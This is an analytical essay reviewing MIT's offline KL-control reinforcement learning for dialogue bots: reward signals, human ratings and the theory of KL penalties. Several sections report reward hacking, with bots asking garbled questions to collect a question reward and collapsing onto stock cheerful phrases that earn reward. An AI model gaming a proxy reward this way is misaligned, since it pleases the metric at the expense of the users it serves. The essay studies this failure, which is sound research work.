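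| Word similarity | Words that the reply shares with the user's message | No | – | 0.15 |
| Bot question | 0.5 for a question word, 0.5 for a question mark | No | 0.157 | 0.10 |
| Bot sentiment | Emoji score of the bot's reply | No | – | 0.10 |
| Utterance repetition | Minus the number of repeated words in the reply | No | – | 0.15 |
| Conversation repetition | Minus the number of repeated words in the conversation | No | – | 0.15 |

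A sentence-embedding model converts a sentence into a list of numbers, so that sentences with similar meanings get similar lists. The repetition counts exclude stop words, very common words such as "the".

These measures are crude. "I know what you mean" gets half the question reward although it isn't a question. Counting every "ha" as laughter would include the ones in "that" and "what", but *Way Off-Policy Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning of Implicit Human Preferences in Dialog* describes laughter as extremely rare, so the program probably excluded ordinary words.

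A bot can earn some of these rewards whatever the user does next. It fully controls its own questions, sentiment and repetition, which is how Batch Q could exploit the question reward. A bot can also raise its similarity reward by echoing the user, because similarity compares its reply with a message the user has already written. The papers nevertheless group similarity with the human signals, and the 2019 "human reward" score includes it.

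If similarity is counted among the signals that the bot controls, the user's reaction accounts for about 70% of the total weight in 2019 and only 20% in 2020. The later reward therefore depends much less on human reactions than the papers' emphasis on implicit feedback suggests. However, a signal's influence also depends on its range. A ten-word answer scores 10 on words elicited, whereas the question reward never exceeds 1. If the program used these raw scores in 2019, the ten words contributed 1.48 to the total, while the question reward could contribute at most 0.16. Neither paper specifies whether the program put the signals on a common scale before adding them.

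### Choosing signals by users' votes

Jaques and colleagues had about 30 candidate signals to choose from for the 2020 paper. They sorted the bots' replies into upvoted, downvoted and neutral groups and compared each signal's average standardised score across the groups. User sentiment, user laughter, both similarity measures, bot sentiment and low repetition were among the signals that agreed with the votes. Conversation length and specificity, a measure of how unusual the words are, were no higher in upvoted replies. They also computed a toxicity score from a classifier of offensive comments, but gave it no weight.

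The final selection doesn't follow the votes exactly. The appendix lists the bot's own laughter among the signals that agreed with the votes, but it has no weight in the reward. Questions are missing from that list but have a weight of 0.10.

This method uses explicit feedback to select implicit feedback, which makes sense when votes are scarce. A few hundred votes may be enough to show that people tend to like cheerful replies, but too few to train a bot directly. But scarce votes also make the selection less reliable. With 30 candidate signals, one or two could pass a 5% significance test by chance. The comparison also uses other bots' replies, so the chosen signals may stop tracking what people like once a new bot maximises them (Goodhart's law).

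The result for conversation length is especially hard to interpret. A vote applies to one reply, but all the replies in a conversation share the same N. If the group used its discount factor of γ = 0.5 here too, the formula for spreading the reward gives an early reply less the longer the conversation continues, and gives the most to replies just before the user left. The replies in a four-turn conversation get 0.5, 1, 2 and 4, while the first reply in a ten-turn conversation gets only 0.02. At γ = 0.99, the first reply would get 3.9 in the four-turn conversation and 9.1 in the ten-turn one, as one would want. The lack of agreement with the votes is a good reason to drop this signal, but it is weak evidence about whether people enjoy long conversations with a bot.

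The researchers set the weights for the signals by hand. They tried three sets, starting with equal weights, and chatted with the resulting bots to see which behaved as they wanted, so the reward partly reflects their own taste in chatbots. The set they chose gave slightly more weight to similarity and low repetition. All the bots that used the combined reward had these weights, so the choice doesn't affect comparisons between learning methods.

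### From the user's answer to a training target

In the exam example, suppose that DeepMoji gives both the bot's reply and the user's answer a sentiment of 0.5, and that the reply has a sentence similarity of 0.4 to "I passed my exam!". The user's "haha" contains two laughs, the bot's question earns the full 1, and there are no shared or repeated words. With the 2020 weights and raw scores, the reward is

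r = 0.10 · 0.5 + 0.10 · 0.5 + 0.10 · 2 + 0.10 · 1 + 0.15 · 0.4 = 0.46

The two sentiment scores contribute 0.05 each, laughter 0.20, the question 0.10 and similarity 0.06.

The update for the question mark differs from those for the earlier tokens because the user speaks next. The method in the 2019 preprint appends the user's recorded answer to the conversation, then uses the estimated values for the first token of the bot's next turn.

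VHRED's three recurrent networks suit this procedure. The encoder reads the user's answer, the context network updates its summary of the conversation once per utterance, and the decoder produces an output for each of the 20,000 tokens that could open the next reply. Ψ-learning combines these outputs in the soft backup, so the target doesn't depend only on how the old bot continued.

Suppose that the prior gives the question mark a probability of 0.8 and the soft backup for the next turn is 0.10. With c = 2 and γ = 0.5, the target for the question mark is

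0.46/2 + log 0.8 + 0.5 · 0.10 = 0.23 − 0.22 + 0.05 = 0.06

Without the laugh, and with all else equal, the reward would have been 0.26 and the target −0.04. The laugh therefore adds 0.10 nats to the target, which would raise the odds of that token by about 10% if the network learned the target exactly.

The group trained on batches of 32 examples with a learning rate of 0.0001. They used a smooth L1 loss, which grows with the square of small errors but only in proportion to large ones, so that a few extreme targets don't dominate an update. They also capped the size of the gradients at 1.0 for stability.

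In 2019, training took only 800 to 1,000 batches. The 2020 paper reports 2,000 epochs, but "epoch" there probably means a single batch. An epoch is normally a full pass through the data, and 2,000 passes would amount to 2.8 million batches in about 30 minutes. That is more than 1,500 per second, which is implausible for a network of this size on one graphics card. The researchers tested three stopping points for each bot by chatting with it and chose 1,600 for KL-control with Q-learning and 1,800 for Ψ-learning.

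### How far back the reward reaches

The calculation above assumes that the last token receives the whole reward. This fits both papers, which describe the reward as coming from the user's response to a finished reply, but neither states which token receives it. Ecosyste.ms' *Neural Chat*, a catalogue entry for a copy of the released model code, includes instructions for training the original language models, evaluating them and chatting with them, but none for assigning rewards to tokens.

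Under this assumption, each step back through the reply halves the credit:

| Token | Tokens before the end | Share of the reward |
|---|---|---|
| ? | 0 | 100% |
| now | 1 | 50% |
| do | 2 | 25% |
| what | 5 | 3.1% |
| great | 7 | 0.8% |
| that | 9 | 0.2% |

The user may have laughed because the bot was enthusiastic, but "great" gets less than 1% of the credit. For the opening word, the 0.23 nats of scaled reward shrink to 0.0004, which changes its odds by less than 0.05%. The reward therefore has the least effect on the first few words, which largely determine what kind of reply follows.

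The slow target network would delay even this small share. Credit moves back one token at a time, and the target network's lag delays each step. If the Q-network matched every target immediately and learned each token's value separately, the first token would have received about half of its 0.2% share after 1,800 updates. After the 800 to 1,000 updates of the 2019 study, it would have received only 2% to 7% of that share. In the real network, shared weights could spread credit faster or distort it.

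If the program instead gave the full reward to every token of the reply, the first token's value would include almost twice the reward, roughly 1,000 times as much as when only the last token receives it. Anyone reproducing the work needs to know which version the group used.

In both versions, the bot has almost no incentive to say something now for a reward several turns later. Suppose every reply has ten tokens. With the reward on the last token, the user's reaction to the next reply adds only 0.1% of its value to the last token of the current one. With the reward on every token, that reaction adds almost its full value, but the reaction to the reply after that adds only 0.1%.

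This weakens one of Jaques and colleagues' arguments for reinforcement learning, which is that it is the only current option for maximising user feedback over the course of a conversation. The method can do this in principle, but at γ = 0.5 the objective covers little more than the present reply and perhaps the next. If the bots had better conversations, the most likely explanation is that their individual replies were more pleasing.

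Signals that cover the whole conversation partly avoid this limit, because the program adds them to the current reward without discounting them token by token. In 2019 these were sentiment transition and conversation length, though the length formula has its own problem with discounting. In 2020 only conversation repetition remained. Its effect is still limited because the bot's context holds only the latest five utterances, including the user's, so the bot can avoid repeating something it said ten turns ago only by favouring varied words in general.

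A higher discount factor would pass more of a reward back to earlier tokens. At 0.9, the first of ten tokens would get 39% of a last-token reward. But the limit on accumulated error, δ/(1 − γ), would rise from 2δ to 10δ, which is a serious drawback in offline training.

Another solution is to make fewer, larger decisions. In *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Open-Domain Dialog*, Saleh, Jaques and colleagues applied rewards to whole utterances by using policy gradients to adjust a hidden variable that VHRED-type models sample once per reply. They tested this on the same chat platform and report that it improved learning of conversational rewards that word-level training handles poorly. With one decision per reply, even a discount factor of 0.5 would preserve half the credit after one turn and about 6% after four.

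## What the human evaluations found

In 2019 and again in 2020, the MIT group paid people to chat with its bots and rate them. In both studies, the KL-control bots scored higher than bots trained by other offline methods but lower than the language model they had started from.

### How the studies worked

The rating procedure came from *Approximating Interactive Human Evaluation with Self-Play for Open-Domain Dialog Systems*, an earlier paper in which the same group (Ghandeharioun, Shen and colleagues, 2019) criticised the usual practice of having judges read single replies to fixed contexts. A bot that answers "you're weird" with "i'm sorry" looks sensible in such a test, but a person who chats with it soon finds that it apologises repeatedly. The group therefore asked people to hold a conversation with each bot before rating it from 1 to 7 on quality, fluency, diversity, relatedness (how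 well its replies fit what the user wrote) and empathy. The five scores sum to between 5 and 35, with a midpoint of 20.

In the 2019 study, 90 Mechanical Turk workers gave 718 ratings, each after at least three turns of conversation. In the 2020 study, 80 workers gave 600 ratings, each after at least six turns. Each bot received about 45 ratings in the first study and 40 in the second.

The 2020 bots also started from a different prior, the plain VHRED model, while the 2019 bots started from VHRED-EI, a version with 95.4 million parameters that also learned to predict the sentiment and meaning of each utterance. The saved conversations and the reward formula differed too, so totals from the two studies aren't directly comparable.

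Each worker in 2020 rated seven or eight bots. At 40 ratings per bot, 600 ratings cover 15 bots, and the total is exactly 600 if 40 workers rated seven of the bots and the other 40 rated the remaining eight. Jaques and colleagues don't describe how they assigned bots to workers, but they list eight bots that learned from a single reward in one table and the bots used to compare learning methods in another, so each group of workers may have rated the bots from only one table. If so, a comparison between the tables also depends on how generous each group was.

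### Ratings of the learning methods

The table gives each bot's total rating with its 95% confidence interval. Human reward is a standardised score for users' positive reactions to a bot. The 2019 figures come from the appendix of the 2020 paper, which reprints them.

| Bot | Total, 2020 | Human reward, 2020 | Total, 2019 | Human reward, 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prior, without reinforcement learning | 16.03 ± 1.93 | −0.04 | 18.59 ± 1.76 | −0.05 |
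| KL-control with Q-learning | 12.18 ± 1.59 | 0.10 | 13.98 ± 1.81 | 0.01 |
| KL-control with Ψ-learning | 11.30 ± 1.63 | 0.25 | 14.67 ± 1.82 | 0.03 |
| DBCQ | 10.17 ± 1.29 | −0.20 | 10.58 ± 1.55 | −0.02 |
| Batch Q with dropout | 9.38 ± 1.31 | −0.12 | 11.07 ± 1.82 | 0.03 |
| Batch Q | 8.70 ± 0.97 | 0.01 | 11.91 ± 1.58 | 0.00 |

The 2019 total for Batch Q is probably a misprint, because the bot's five scores add up to 10.92, not 11.91.

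Both studies compared the KL-control bots with DBCQ and the two versions of Batch Q using an analysis of variance, which tests whether groups differ by more than the spread within them would explain. The difference was significant in 2019 (F = 4.781, p < .05) and in 2020 (F = 7.328, p < .005). This is good evidence that the penalty helped, since the difference appeared with two different priors and two sets of raters.

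The test doesn't show that every KL-control bot beat every rival. If we treat the ratings as independent, KL-control with Q-learning led Batch Q by 3.48 ± 1.86 points in 2020, but led DBCQ by only 2.01 ± 2.05. The Ψ-learning bot led DBCQ by 1.13 ± 2.08. In 2019, both KL-control bots were clearly ahead of DBCQ. These intervals are rough because the same worker rated several bots, and a generous worker would raise all their scores together. Calculating the intervals from the individual ratings would probably make them narrower.

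DBCQ's total score also overstates its quality. In 2020 it had the highest diversity score of the offline bots in the table (3.22) and the lowest fluency score (1.49), because its replies varied the way random text does. With diversity excluded from the total, KL-control with Q-learning scores 2.58 points higher than DBCQ, and the Ψ-learning bot scores 2.05 points higher.

The ratings give little evidence that the dropout minimum helps. Jaques and colleagues credit it with modest improvements in fluency. Adding it to Batch Q raised the fluency rating from 2.36 to 2.46 in the 2019 study but lowered it from 2.85 to 2.15 in the 2020 study. Both studies tested this change only on Batch Q, so the ratings don't show what dropout contributed to the full method.

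Ψ-learning did not consistently beat Q-learning with a log-prior reward. It was 0.69 points ahead in 2019 and 0.88 points behind in 2020, and both differences are well within the margin of error. *Way Off-Policy Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning of Implicit Human Preferences in Dialog* reports that in the top conversations of the 2019 study, the Q-learning bot collected the most reward despite its lower ratings. Ψ-learning includes an entropy term to keep replies varied, yet users rated the Q-learning bot as more diverse in both years (3.42 against 2.82 in 2019, and 2.65 against 2.30 in 2020). These differences are too small to show that the entropy term did harm, but there is no sign that it helped.

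### The untouched language model

The prior scored 3.92 ± 2.53 points higher than the better of the two KL-control bots in the 2019 study and 3.85 ± 2.50 points higher in the 2020 study. It also received the most favourable votes on single replies in both studies. Jaques and colleagues acknowledge in both papers that reinforcement learning did not improve on the prior's quality ratings, and in their published abstract they claim an advantage only over other offline methods.

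Diversity accounts for the largest part of the prior's lead, 1.84 points in 2019 and 1.40 in 2020, but the prior would still lead by about two points without that scale. The 2020 result is less clear on the quality scale alone, where the prior scored 2.65 and KL-control with Q-learning scored 2.23, a difference of 0.42 ± 0.64. In 2019, the Ψ-learning bot scored about the same as its prior on empathy (3.47 and 3.45).

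Human raters gave all of these bots low scores. Even the 2019 prior scored below the midpoint of 20, and the 2020 prior averaged 3.2 out of 7 per scale.

The researchers themselves chatted with the RL bots to choose their saved versions and reward weights. This should have helped the RL bots against the prior, so their lower ratings are more convincing. It is a bigger concern for comparisons among the RL bots, because a researcher who knows which method produced a bot may judge it more kindly, and Jaques and colleagues mention no precaution against this. However, they gave every bot the same number of tries.

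Jaques and colleagues suggest that a lower rating may be acceptable in some applications. A chatbot's operator may need it to be polite and positive even if some users then enjoy the conversation less. That argument depends on whether training changed the behaviour the reward measured.

### More positive reactions

In the 2020 evaluation, the KL-control bots had human reward scores of 0.10 and 0.25, compared with −0.04 for the prior, so people wrote more positively and laughed more when talking to them. A bot trained to maximise the sentiment of its own replies also sounded more positive than VHRED or VHRED-EI, and its users responded more positively. VHRED-EI had learned about sentiment from an additional prediction task, so the reward was more effective than that task at changing the bot's tone.

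The paper gives no confidence intervals for human reward. The Ψ-learning bot leads the prior by 0.29 standard deviations. If the program standardised one score per conversation, the standard error of this lead would be about 0.22, and the lead could easily be due to chance. If it standardised one score per user message, 40 conversations of at least six turns would give a standard error of at most about 0.09, though messages from the same person aren't fully independent.

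The finding that KL-control drew warmer reactions than the other methods rests mainly on the 2020 study, because the 2019 study gives it much weaker support. In the 2019 study, the Ψ-learning bot's human reward was 0.03, the same as that of Batch Q with dropout, and the prior's was −0.05.

### Bots trained on a single reward

Each study also included eight bots that used the full Way Off-Policy method but learned from only one signal.

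| Reward | Total, 2019 | Total, 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Low repetition | – | 15.48 ± 1.97 |
| User sentiment | 15.40 ± 1.49 | 14.40 ± 2.25 |
| Bot question | 14.71 ± 1.63 | 14.05 ± 2.14 |
| Word similarity | – | 14.60 ± 2.00 |
| Manual votes | 13.00 ± 1.65 | 14.53 ± 1.96 |
| User laughter | 12.98 ± 1.60 | 14.28 ± 1.96 |
| Words elicited | 13.70 ± 1.44 | – |
| Sentiment transition | 13.60 ± 1.63 | – |
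| Conversation length | 13.57 ± 1.84 | – |
| Sentence similarity | 12.43 ± 1.75 | 12.85 ± 1.77 |
| Bot sentiment | – | 12.05 ± 1.91 |

The bot rewarded for user sentiment had the highest total score in the 2019 paper, and the bot rewarded for low repetition had the highest in the 2020 paper. Jaques and colleagues also single out the user sentiment bot in 2020 because it scored highest for quality. It led the word-similarity bot by 0.02 points on that scale, and each score had an interval of about half a point.

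These rankings are mostly noise. The standard error of each 2020 total is about 1 point. If all eight bots had been equally good, the top scorer would have landed about 1.4 points above their average by chance, and the low-repetition bot scored 1.45 above it. The order also changed between the studies. Among the four signals that were identical in both, user sentiment ranked first in 2019 and manual votes ranked first in 2020, when all four were within half a point of each other. Sentence similarity did poorly in both studies, even though each used a different sentence-embedding model, which casts doubt on giving it one of the highest weights in the combined reward.

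The low-repetition bot came closest to its prior, scoring 0.55 ± 2.76 points lower. It scored higher than the prior on relatedness (2.63 against 2.43) and empathy (3.65 against 3.08). Its whole deficit came from diversity, where it scored 1.10 points lower even though its reward penalised repeated words. With so few ratings, the bot may have been slightly better than the prior or a good deal worse.

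All eight single-reward bots of 2020 outscored the Ψ-learning bot trained on the combined reward, averaging 14.03 to its 11.30. In 2019, however, the combined reward produced a better total than six of the eight single ones, so the 2020 result is weaker evidence against combining rewards than it looks. If separate groups of workers rated the two sets of bots in 2020, a more generous group could also account for part of the difference.

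The strength of the rewards may also have affected the ratings. KL-control keeps a bot near its prior when the reward is weak, and people liked the prior. A bot trained on a single signal that rarely varied might therefore have been rated well because it barely differed from the prior. The papers don't report how far each single-reward bot moved from the prior, so we can't conclude from a high rating that the signal was a good one.

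Jaques and colleagues conclude that implicit signals outperformed manual votes because people voted too seldom to provide a useful training signal. Voting takes effort, and workers rarely voted even though their instructions asked them to. The bot trained on votes had a vote score of −0.05, the second lowest of the eight bots, but its total rating in 2020 was the third highest, above those of the bots trained on user sentiment and user laughter. These results support the claim that votes were too sparse to teach the bot to win votes, but they don't show that the implicit signals led to better conversations.

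### Explanations for the lower ratings

Jaques and colleagues offer two reasons why their bots fell short of the prior. The rewards probably didn't cover everything that makes a conversation good, and the bots had only a small batch of conversations to learn from. The second reason also appears in the 2019 preprint.

The 2020 results fit the first explanation. The KL-control bots earned more human reward than the prior but received lower ratings, as we would expect if the reward left out something people cared about. Among the single-reward bots, the one that learned to sound positive had the highest human reward (0.14) and the lowest total rating. The word-similarity bot had the lowest human reward (−0.18) and the second-highest total.

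Similar signals had predicted human ratings better in earlier work, before bots were trained on them. Ghandeharioun and colleagues modelled people's quality ratings as a weighted sum of measures such as sentiment, laughter, questions and similarity. To predict each bot's rating, they fitted the weights to the other bots' ratings and applied the formula to 100 ten-turn conversations the bot had with itself. The predictions correlated with the actual ratings at more than 0.7. In the 2020 study, the correlation between human reward and total rating was only about 0.16 across the six bots in the comparison of methods, and −0.23 across the eight single-reward bots. Both correlations are very uncertain with so few bots, and human reward is calculated differently from the earlier formula. Still, the drop is what we would expect from Goodhart's law when bots are trained to maximise the signals.

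The second explanation is harder to test because the group never trained the same bot on different amounts of conversation. The closest comparison is between the two studies. The number of recorded pairs roughly tripled, but the two KL-control bots were on average 4.3 points behind their prior both times, even though the 2020 prior was the simpler model and should have been easier to improve on. A much larger collection may still help.

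Errors in training could also have lowered the ratings, even with a perfect reward. The bot trained on votes provides some evidence of this. Most replies received no vote, so its reward was nearly always the same, and with no reward at all the best policy under KL-control is the prior. Yet this bot scored 5.59 ± 2.41 points below the prior in 2019 and 1.50 ± 2.75 points below it in 2020. The rare votes could also explain the gap, though, because standardising the reward would have made each one count heavily. If 1% of replies had received an upvote, for example, each upvote would have become a reward of about 10, enough to pull the bot toward a handful of replies. Training a bot with a reward of zero everywhere would show whether training errors lower the ratings, because any fall would have to come from them.

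*Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Open-Domain Dialog*, a related study by members of the group, suggests that choosing tokens one at a time was part of the problem. The study tested bots with 100 Mechanical Turk workers on the same chat platform. The new bots learned by talking to a fixed copy of the model, so they could generate as much conversation as they needed. Their rewards covered sentiment, questions, repetition, similarity and toxicity. People rated the earlier offline Ψ-learning bot, included for comparison, below every new model and below two language models trained without reinforcement learning, a third sign that offline training had made the bots less enjoyable.

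Unlimited practice with a simulated partner was not enough by itself to improve human ratings. A bot that adjusted its word choices by policy gradients became more positive and less toxic, but people rated it slightly below VHRED, the model it had started from. A bot that also adjusted one hidden variable per reply scored above VHRED, which shows that reinforcement learning could improve on this kind of language model. The comparison with the offline bots is indirect, because those bots learned from conversations with people and used a different learning algorithm and different rewards.

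When the only reward was for asking questions, the word-level bot learned to repeat a single question and scored 2.45 for diversity, while the bot that also made decisions about whole replies scored 4.47. People chatted longest with the repetitive bot but gave it the lowest ratings of all ten single-reward bots in that study.

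## Degenerate outputs that the penalty removed and those it left

The transcripts show the reasons for the low ratings. Batch Q, which had no penalty, wrote long, garbled questions, and DBCQ's replies were close to random text. The KL-control bots wrote ordinary English but kept repeating a few cheerful, polite phrases. These failures have different causes, and the penalty counters only some of them.

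| Output | Bot | Most likely cause | Under KL-control |
|---|---|---|---|
| A question in every reply | Batch Q | The reward for questions | Rarer under the combined reward |
| Garbled phrases, replies of 30 tokens | Batch Q | Inflated values for improbable words | Largely gone |
| Near-random text | DBCQ | Ranking plausible words by meaningless values | Largely gone |
| Stock cheerful replies | KL-control | Rewards that such replies tend to earn | Remains |
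| Repetition | All the offline bots | Narrow data, and possibly training errors | Reduced, but worse than the prior |

### Questions at full length

When a user opened with "hey, what's up?", Batch Q replied "where did you get??, that sounds so exciting" and then "how do you work for you". Its next reply began "where did you say to me?" and later included "you want to talk to you about you". When the user thanked it, it began again with the words of its first reply. According to *Way Off-Policy Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning of Implicit Human Preferences in Dialog*, Batch Q asked a question and used all 30 tokens in every turn.

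The reward accounts for the questions, since question words and question marks earn it whether or not the words between them make sense.

The length is harder to explain, because neither version of the combined reward gives points for long replies. If the last token receives the reward, a discount factor of 0.5 makes a positive reward about 1,000 times less valuable when the reply is ten tokens longer. Accurate Q-values would then favour short questions, so the long replies suggest that the estimates for the next word were inflated. A negative reward would instead favour long replies, because delay shrinks a penalty. The 2020 formula does subtract points for repeated words, but Batch Q was already writing long replies in 2019, when the formula had no such term.

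The KL penalty made bots' questions readable but did not stop bots from exploiting a reward for asking them. In 2019, the group trained a KL-control bot on the question reward alone, and the preprint describes it as "easily able to exploit this reward". Users rated this bot's fluency 4.31 out of 7, the highest of the eight single-reward bots.

### Random words from plausible candidates

DBCQ's candidate words come from the prior, but the Q-network that chooses among them has drifted away from ordinary language, so its ranking is a poor guide to which word is best.

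Suppose the prior gives one sensible word a probability of 0.9 and divides the remaining 0.1 among many odd ones. If DBCQ draws ten candidates, at least one is odd 65% of the time. If the Q-values rank the distinct candidates no better than chance, DBCQ picks an odd word 38% of the time, compared with 10% for the prior. Over 20 such choices, the prior avoids odd words about 12% of the time, and DBCQ does so less than 0.01% of the time.

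Each odd word also becomes part of the context used to sample the next candidates from the prior. The prior was trained on human conversation and has little basis for continuing a broken sentence, so later candidates probably get worse too. Because the errors vary with the context, the words vary too, and users rated the result as diverse.

| Bot | Diversity, 2019 | Fluency, 2019 | Diversity, 2020 | Fluency, 2020 |
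|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prior | 4.66 | 4.34 | 4.05 | 3.83 |
| KL-control with Q-learning | 3.42 | 3.24 | 2.65 | 2.88 |
| KL-control with Ψ-learning | 2.82 | 3.73 | 2.30 | 2.73 |
| DBCQ | 3.13 | 1.87 | 3.22 | 1.49 |
| Batch Q | 2.20 | 2.36 | 1.15 | 2.85 |

The claim that KL-control kept the bots fluent rests mostly on the transcripts and the 2019 ratings. In 2020, users rated the two KL-control bots about as fluent as Batch Q, but the ratings differed for diversity and relatedness. Batch Q scored 1.23 for relatedness, and the KL-control bots scored 2.15 and 1.90.

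### Fluent, cheerful and repetitive

A KL-control bot from the 2020 study answered the same "hey, what's up?" with "i hope you have a great day". Its next reply included "i'm so excited, and i'm so excited to meet new people". A bot from the 2019 study included "i'm so happy that you're not alone" in its reply to the greeting. These replies are grammatical but have little to do with what the user wrote.

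The MIT group noticed the change in tone after training and wrote a program to measure it by counting phrases from fixed lists. The program counted "have a great day" and "no worries" as polite, "you're right" and "that's a good idea" as supportive, and "glad" and "looking forward" as cheerful. The 2020 paper added compliments such as "you are the best". Because the group wrote the lists after seeing how the bots talked, the counts are weak evidence of how broad the change was. The counts also ignore context, so "happy" counts as cheerful even in "not happy".

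Bots trained on quite different rewards shifted toward cheerful or polite language. The bot trained only on users' laughter became the most supportive and cheerful of the single-reward bots, and the one trained on the length of users' answers became very polite. The 2019 preprint suggests that such language had drawn positive responses in the saved conversations.

All the 2020 RL bots, including those trained with a KL penalty, repeated themselves more than the prior did, according to the measure of repeated words used in the reward. Jaques and colleagues suggest that, with so little data, the bots had narrowed their output to the kinds of conversation that had earned high rewards.

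The result is surprising because low repetition made up 30% of the weight in the combined reward. One possible reason is that the recorded penalties apply to words the old bots had repeated. Once a new bot has used the same phrase twice, the conversation may be unlike any in the data, with no recorded penalty for a third use. The measure also misses repetition across conversations. A bot that gives every user the same reply, once per conversation, gets a perfect score, and a rater who chats with it only once can't notice the repetition.

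### What a stock reply costs

If the prior writes "i hope you have a great day" in 1% of its replies, a bot that always writes it diverges from the prior by ln 100, or about 4.6 nats, per reply. Without discounting and with c = 2, this bot scores higher than the prior on the KL-control objective if the stock reply earns over 9.2 more reward than the prior's average reply.

The best policy doesn't switch all at once. If the stock reply earns A more than every other reply, its odds grow by a factor of exp(A/2):

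| Extra reward A | Probability of the stock reply |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1% |
| 4 | 7% |
| 9.2 | 50% |
| 13.8 | 91% |
| 18.4 | 99% |

If the prior produces a garbled question like Batch Q's once in a trillion replies, a bot that writes one every time diverges from the prior by 27.6 nats and loses 55 units of reward. If cheerful replies make up 10% of the prior's output, a bot can write only those with a divergence of 2.3 nats and a loss of 4.6 units. The penalty therefore strongly discourages improbable text but only weakly discourages probable text that games the reward, much as it still allowed *Sequence Tutor* to write one-letter molecules.

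But the actual rewards seem too small for this to be the full explanation. The reply to "I passed my exam!" in the earlier example earned a total of 0.46. An advantage of 0.46 would raise the probability of the stock reply only from 1% to about 1.3%, and discounting would make the effect on the opening words even smaller. With rewards of this size, the best policy would be nearly as varied as the prior, yet the diversity rating fell from 4.05 to 2.65 and 2.30. Either the program scaled the rewards up before training, or learning errors pushed the bots well past the optimum of their objective.

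### KL-control as Bayesian inference

In *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) give the most favourable theoretical account of the penalty. They first consider training on reward alone, where the best policy puts all its probability on the single highest-scoring text, or on several if they tie. Korbak and colleagues call this distribution collapse and cite the MIT group's dialogue work as one place where researchers have observed it. Neither better exploration nor a perfect reward would prevent it, and a bot that always gave the same reply would be undesirable even if that reply really were the best.

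With the penalty, the best policy is the pretrained model's distribution multiplied by exp(r/c) and normalised. This has the form of Bayes' rule, where the pretrained model is the prior and the reward acts as evidence about which texts are desirable. Maximising the KL-control objective is the same as minimising the policy's KL divergence from this posterior.

Korbak and colleagues argue that the method succeeds because of the penalty. Reward maximisation without it leads to degenerate text, while other methods that match a target distribution work well without reinforcement learning. They also say that this explains how KL-regularised training keeps the original model's fluency and diversity.

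The dialogue bots lost much of their variety, which the Bayesian account can accommodate but doesn't predict. That account separates two kinds of failure, one where the posterior describes the wrong behaviour and one where training doesn't reach the posterior. Cheerful stock replies look like the first kind, since the reward counted as evidence for them. The loss of variety may partly be the second. The paper acknowledges that a reward model is only a proxy that training can exploit, and that the Bayesian view gives little guidance on settings such as c.

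The companion paper *On Reinforcement Learning and Distribution Matching for Fine-Tuning Language Models* (Korbak, Dymetman and colleagues, 2022) proves the same equivalence and points out another limit. The designer doesn't choose the target distribution freely, because the reward and c determine it. Some goals concern the whole set of outputs, such as mentioning women in half of all texts, and no reward for a single text can express them. Limiting compliments to one reply in twenty would be such a goal. A reward can raise or lower the score of each compliment, but it can't specify how often the bot should give one.

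*Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) accepts the Bayesian result but doubts its practical importance. It notes that an explicit penalty often makes little difference compared with stopping training once the policy reaches a given divergence, and cites a finding that, at the same divergence, the penalty increases proxy reward but not true reward. The MIT group didn't compare the penalty with early stopping. Their unpenalised bots drifted much further from the prior, so the ratings can't show whether the penalty had any effect beyond keeping the bots close to it.

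### Can a penalised policy still collapse?

Researchers disagree about whether a KL penalty prevents mode collapse, in which a model concentrates on a few outputs. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) includes a proof that it does. If the prior gives every action a positive probability, so does the best penalised policy, because multiplying a positive number by an exponential can't produce zero. The paper concludes that the policy "cannot collapse to a deterministic or low-support distribution".

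*KL-regularized reinforcement learning is designed to mode collapse*, a paper by GX-Chen and colleagues that *A Comedy of Estimators* (2025) cites, takes the opposite position in its title. The stock reply example shows how both positions can be true. With 18.4 units of extra reward, the best policy gives the same reply 99% of the time, and every other reply keeps a probability above zero. The proof rules out strict collapse, but a user who talks to this bot for ten turns would probably never see a different reply.

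A modest reward does little for good replies that the prior rarely writes. *SAGE* (2026), which studies training models on problems with checkable answers, notes that the penalised optimum multiplies the prior's probabilities and therefore sharpens likely outputs and suppresses unlikely ones. Suppose users like a fresh joke as much as the stock reply, and both receive the same reward, but the joke is 100 times less probable under the prior. The joke remains 100 times less probable after training, so the bot is still monotonous, with the joke at 0.5% when the stock reply has reached 50%.

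*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes the pressure towards mode collapse to the goal of maximising average reward. On this account, the KL term only counteracts that pressure, so it works only if designers tune its weight carefully. The paper proposes dividing each outcome's reward by that outcome's probability, which lowers the relative reward for responses the model already gives often. The penalty would then only have to keep the model close to the prior.

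*Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) instead attributes the problem to the direction of the divergence. KL-control measures the divergence from the policy to its target, which lets the policy concentrate on outputs that are very likely to be valid. The forward divergence, from the target to the policy, grows without limit as the policy's probability for any output in the target approaches zero, so an objective based on it would reward covering the full range of good outputs.

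Reversing the direction of the KL penalty while still maximising reward is a weaker remedy. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) proves that one strategy can take nearly all the probability under a forward-KL penalty too, if its advantage is large enough. By the paper's formula, the stock reply at c = 2 needs about 198 units of extra reward to reach a probability of 99%, compared with 18.4 under KL-control, so the forward penalty protects far better in this case.

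### Rewards with rare, enormous errors

In the stock-reply example, more reward always requires more divergence. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove that this relationship does not always hold. They treat the measured reward as the sum of true utility and an error, and ask how often the prior's outputs have extreme errors. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than any exponential curve.

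Suppose the prior's outputs receive rewards above t with probability 1/t². Outputs with rewards above 1,000 then occur once in a million, and their average reward is 2,000. A policy that raises their share to 1% gains about 20 units of average reward with a divergence of only 0.08 nats. If it instead produces outputs with rewards above 100,000 once in 10,000 replies, it gains the same 20 units with about 0.001 nats. By moving further into the tail, the policy can reach any average reward with almost no divergence. If the extreme rewards are errors, the higher average doesn't benefit users.

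If the reward has an exponential tail, exceeding t with probability exp(−t), the same gain requires a KL divergence of about 20 nats at either threshold. Kwa and colleagues prove that if utility is unbounded and the error is light-tailed and independent of utility, the best penalised policy can reach any level of utility as the penalty weakens.

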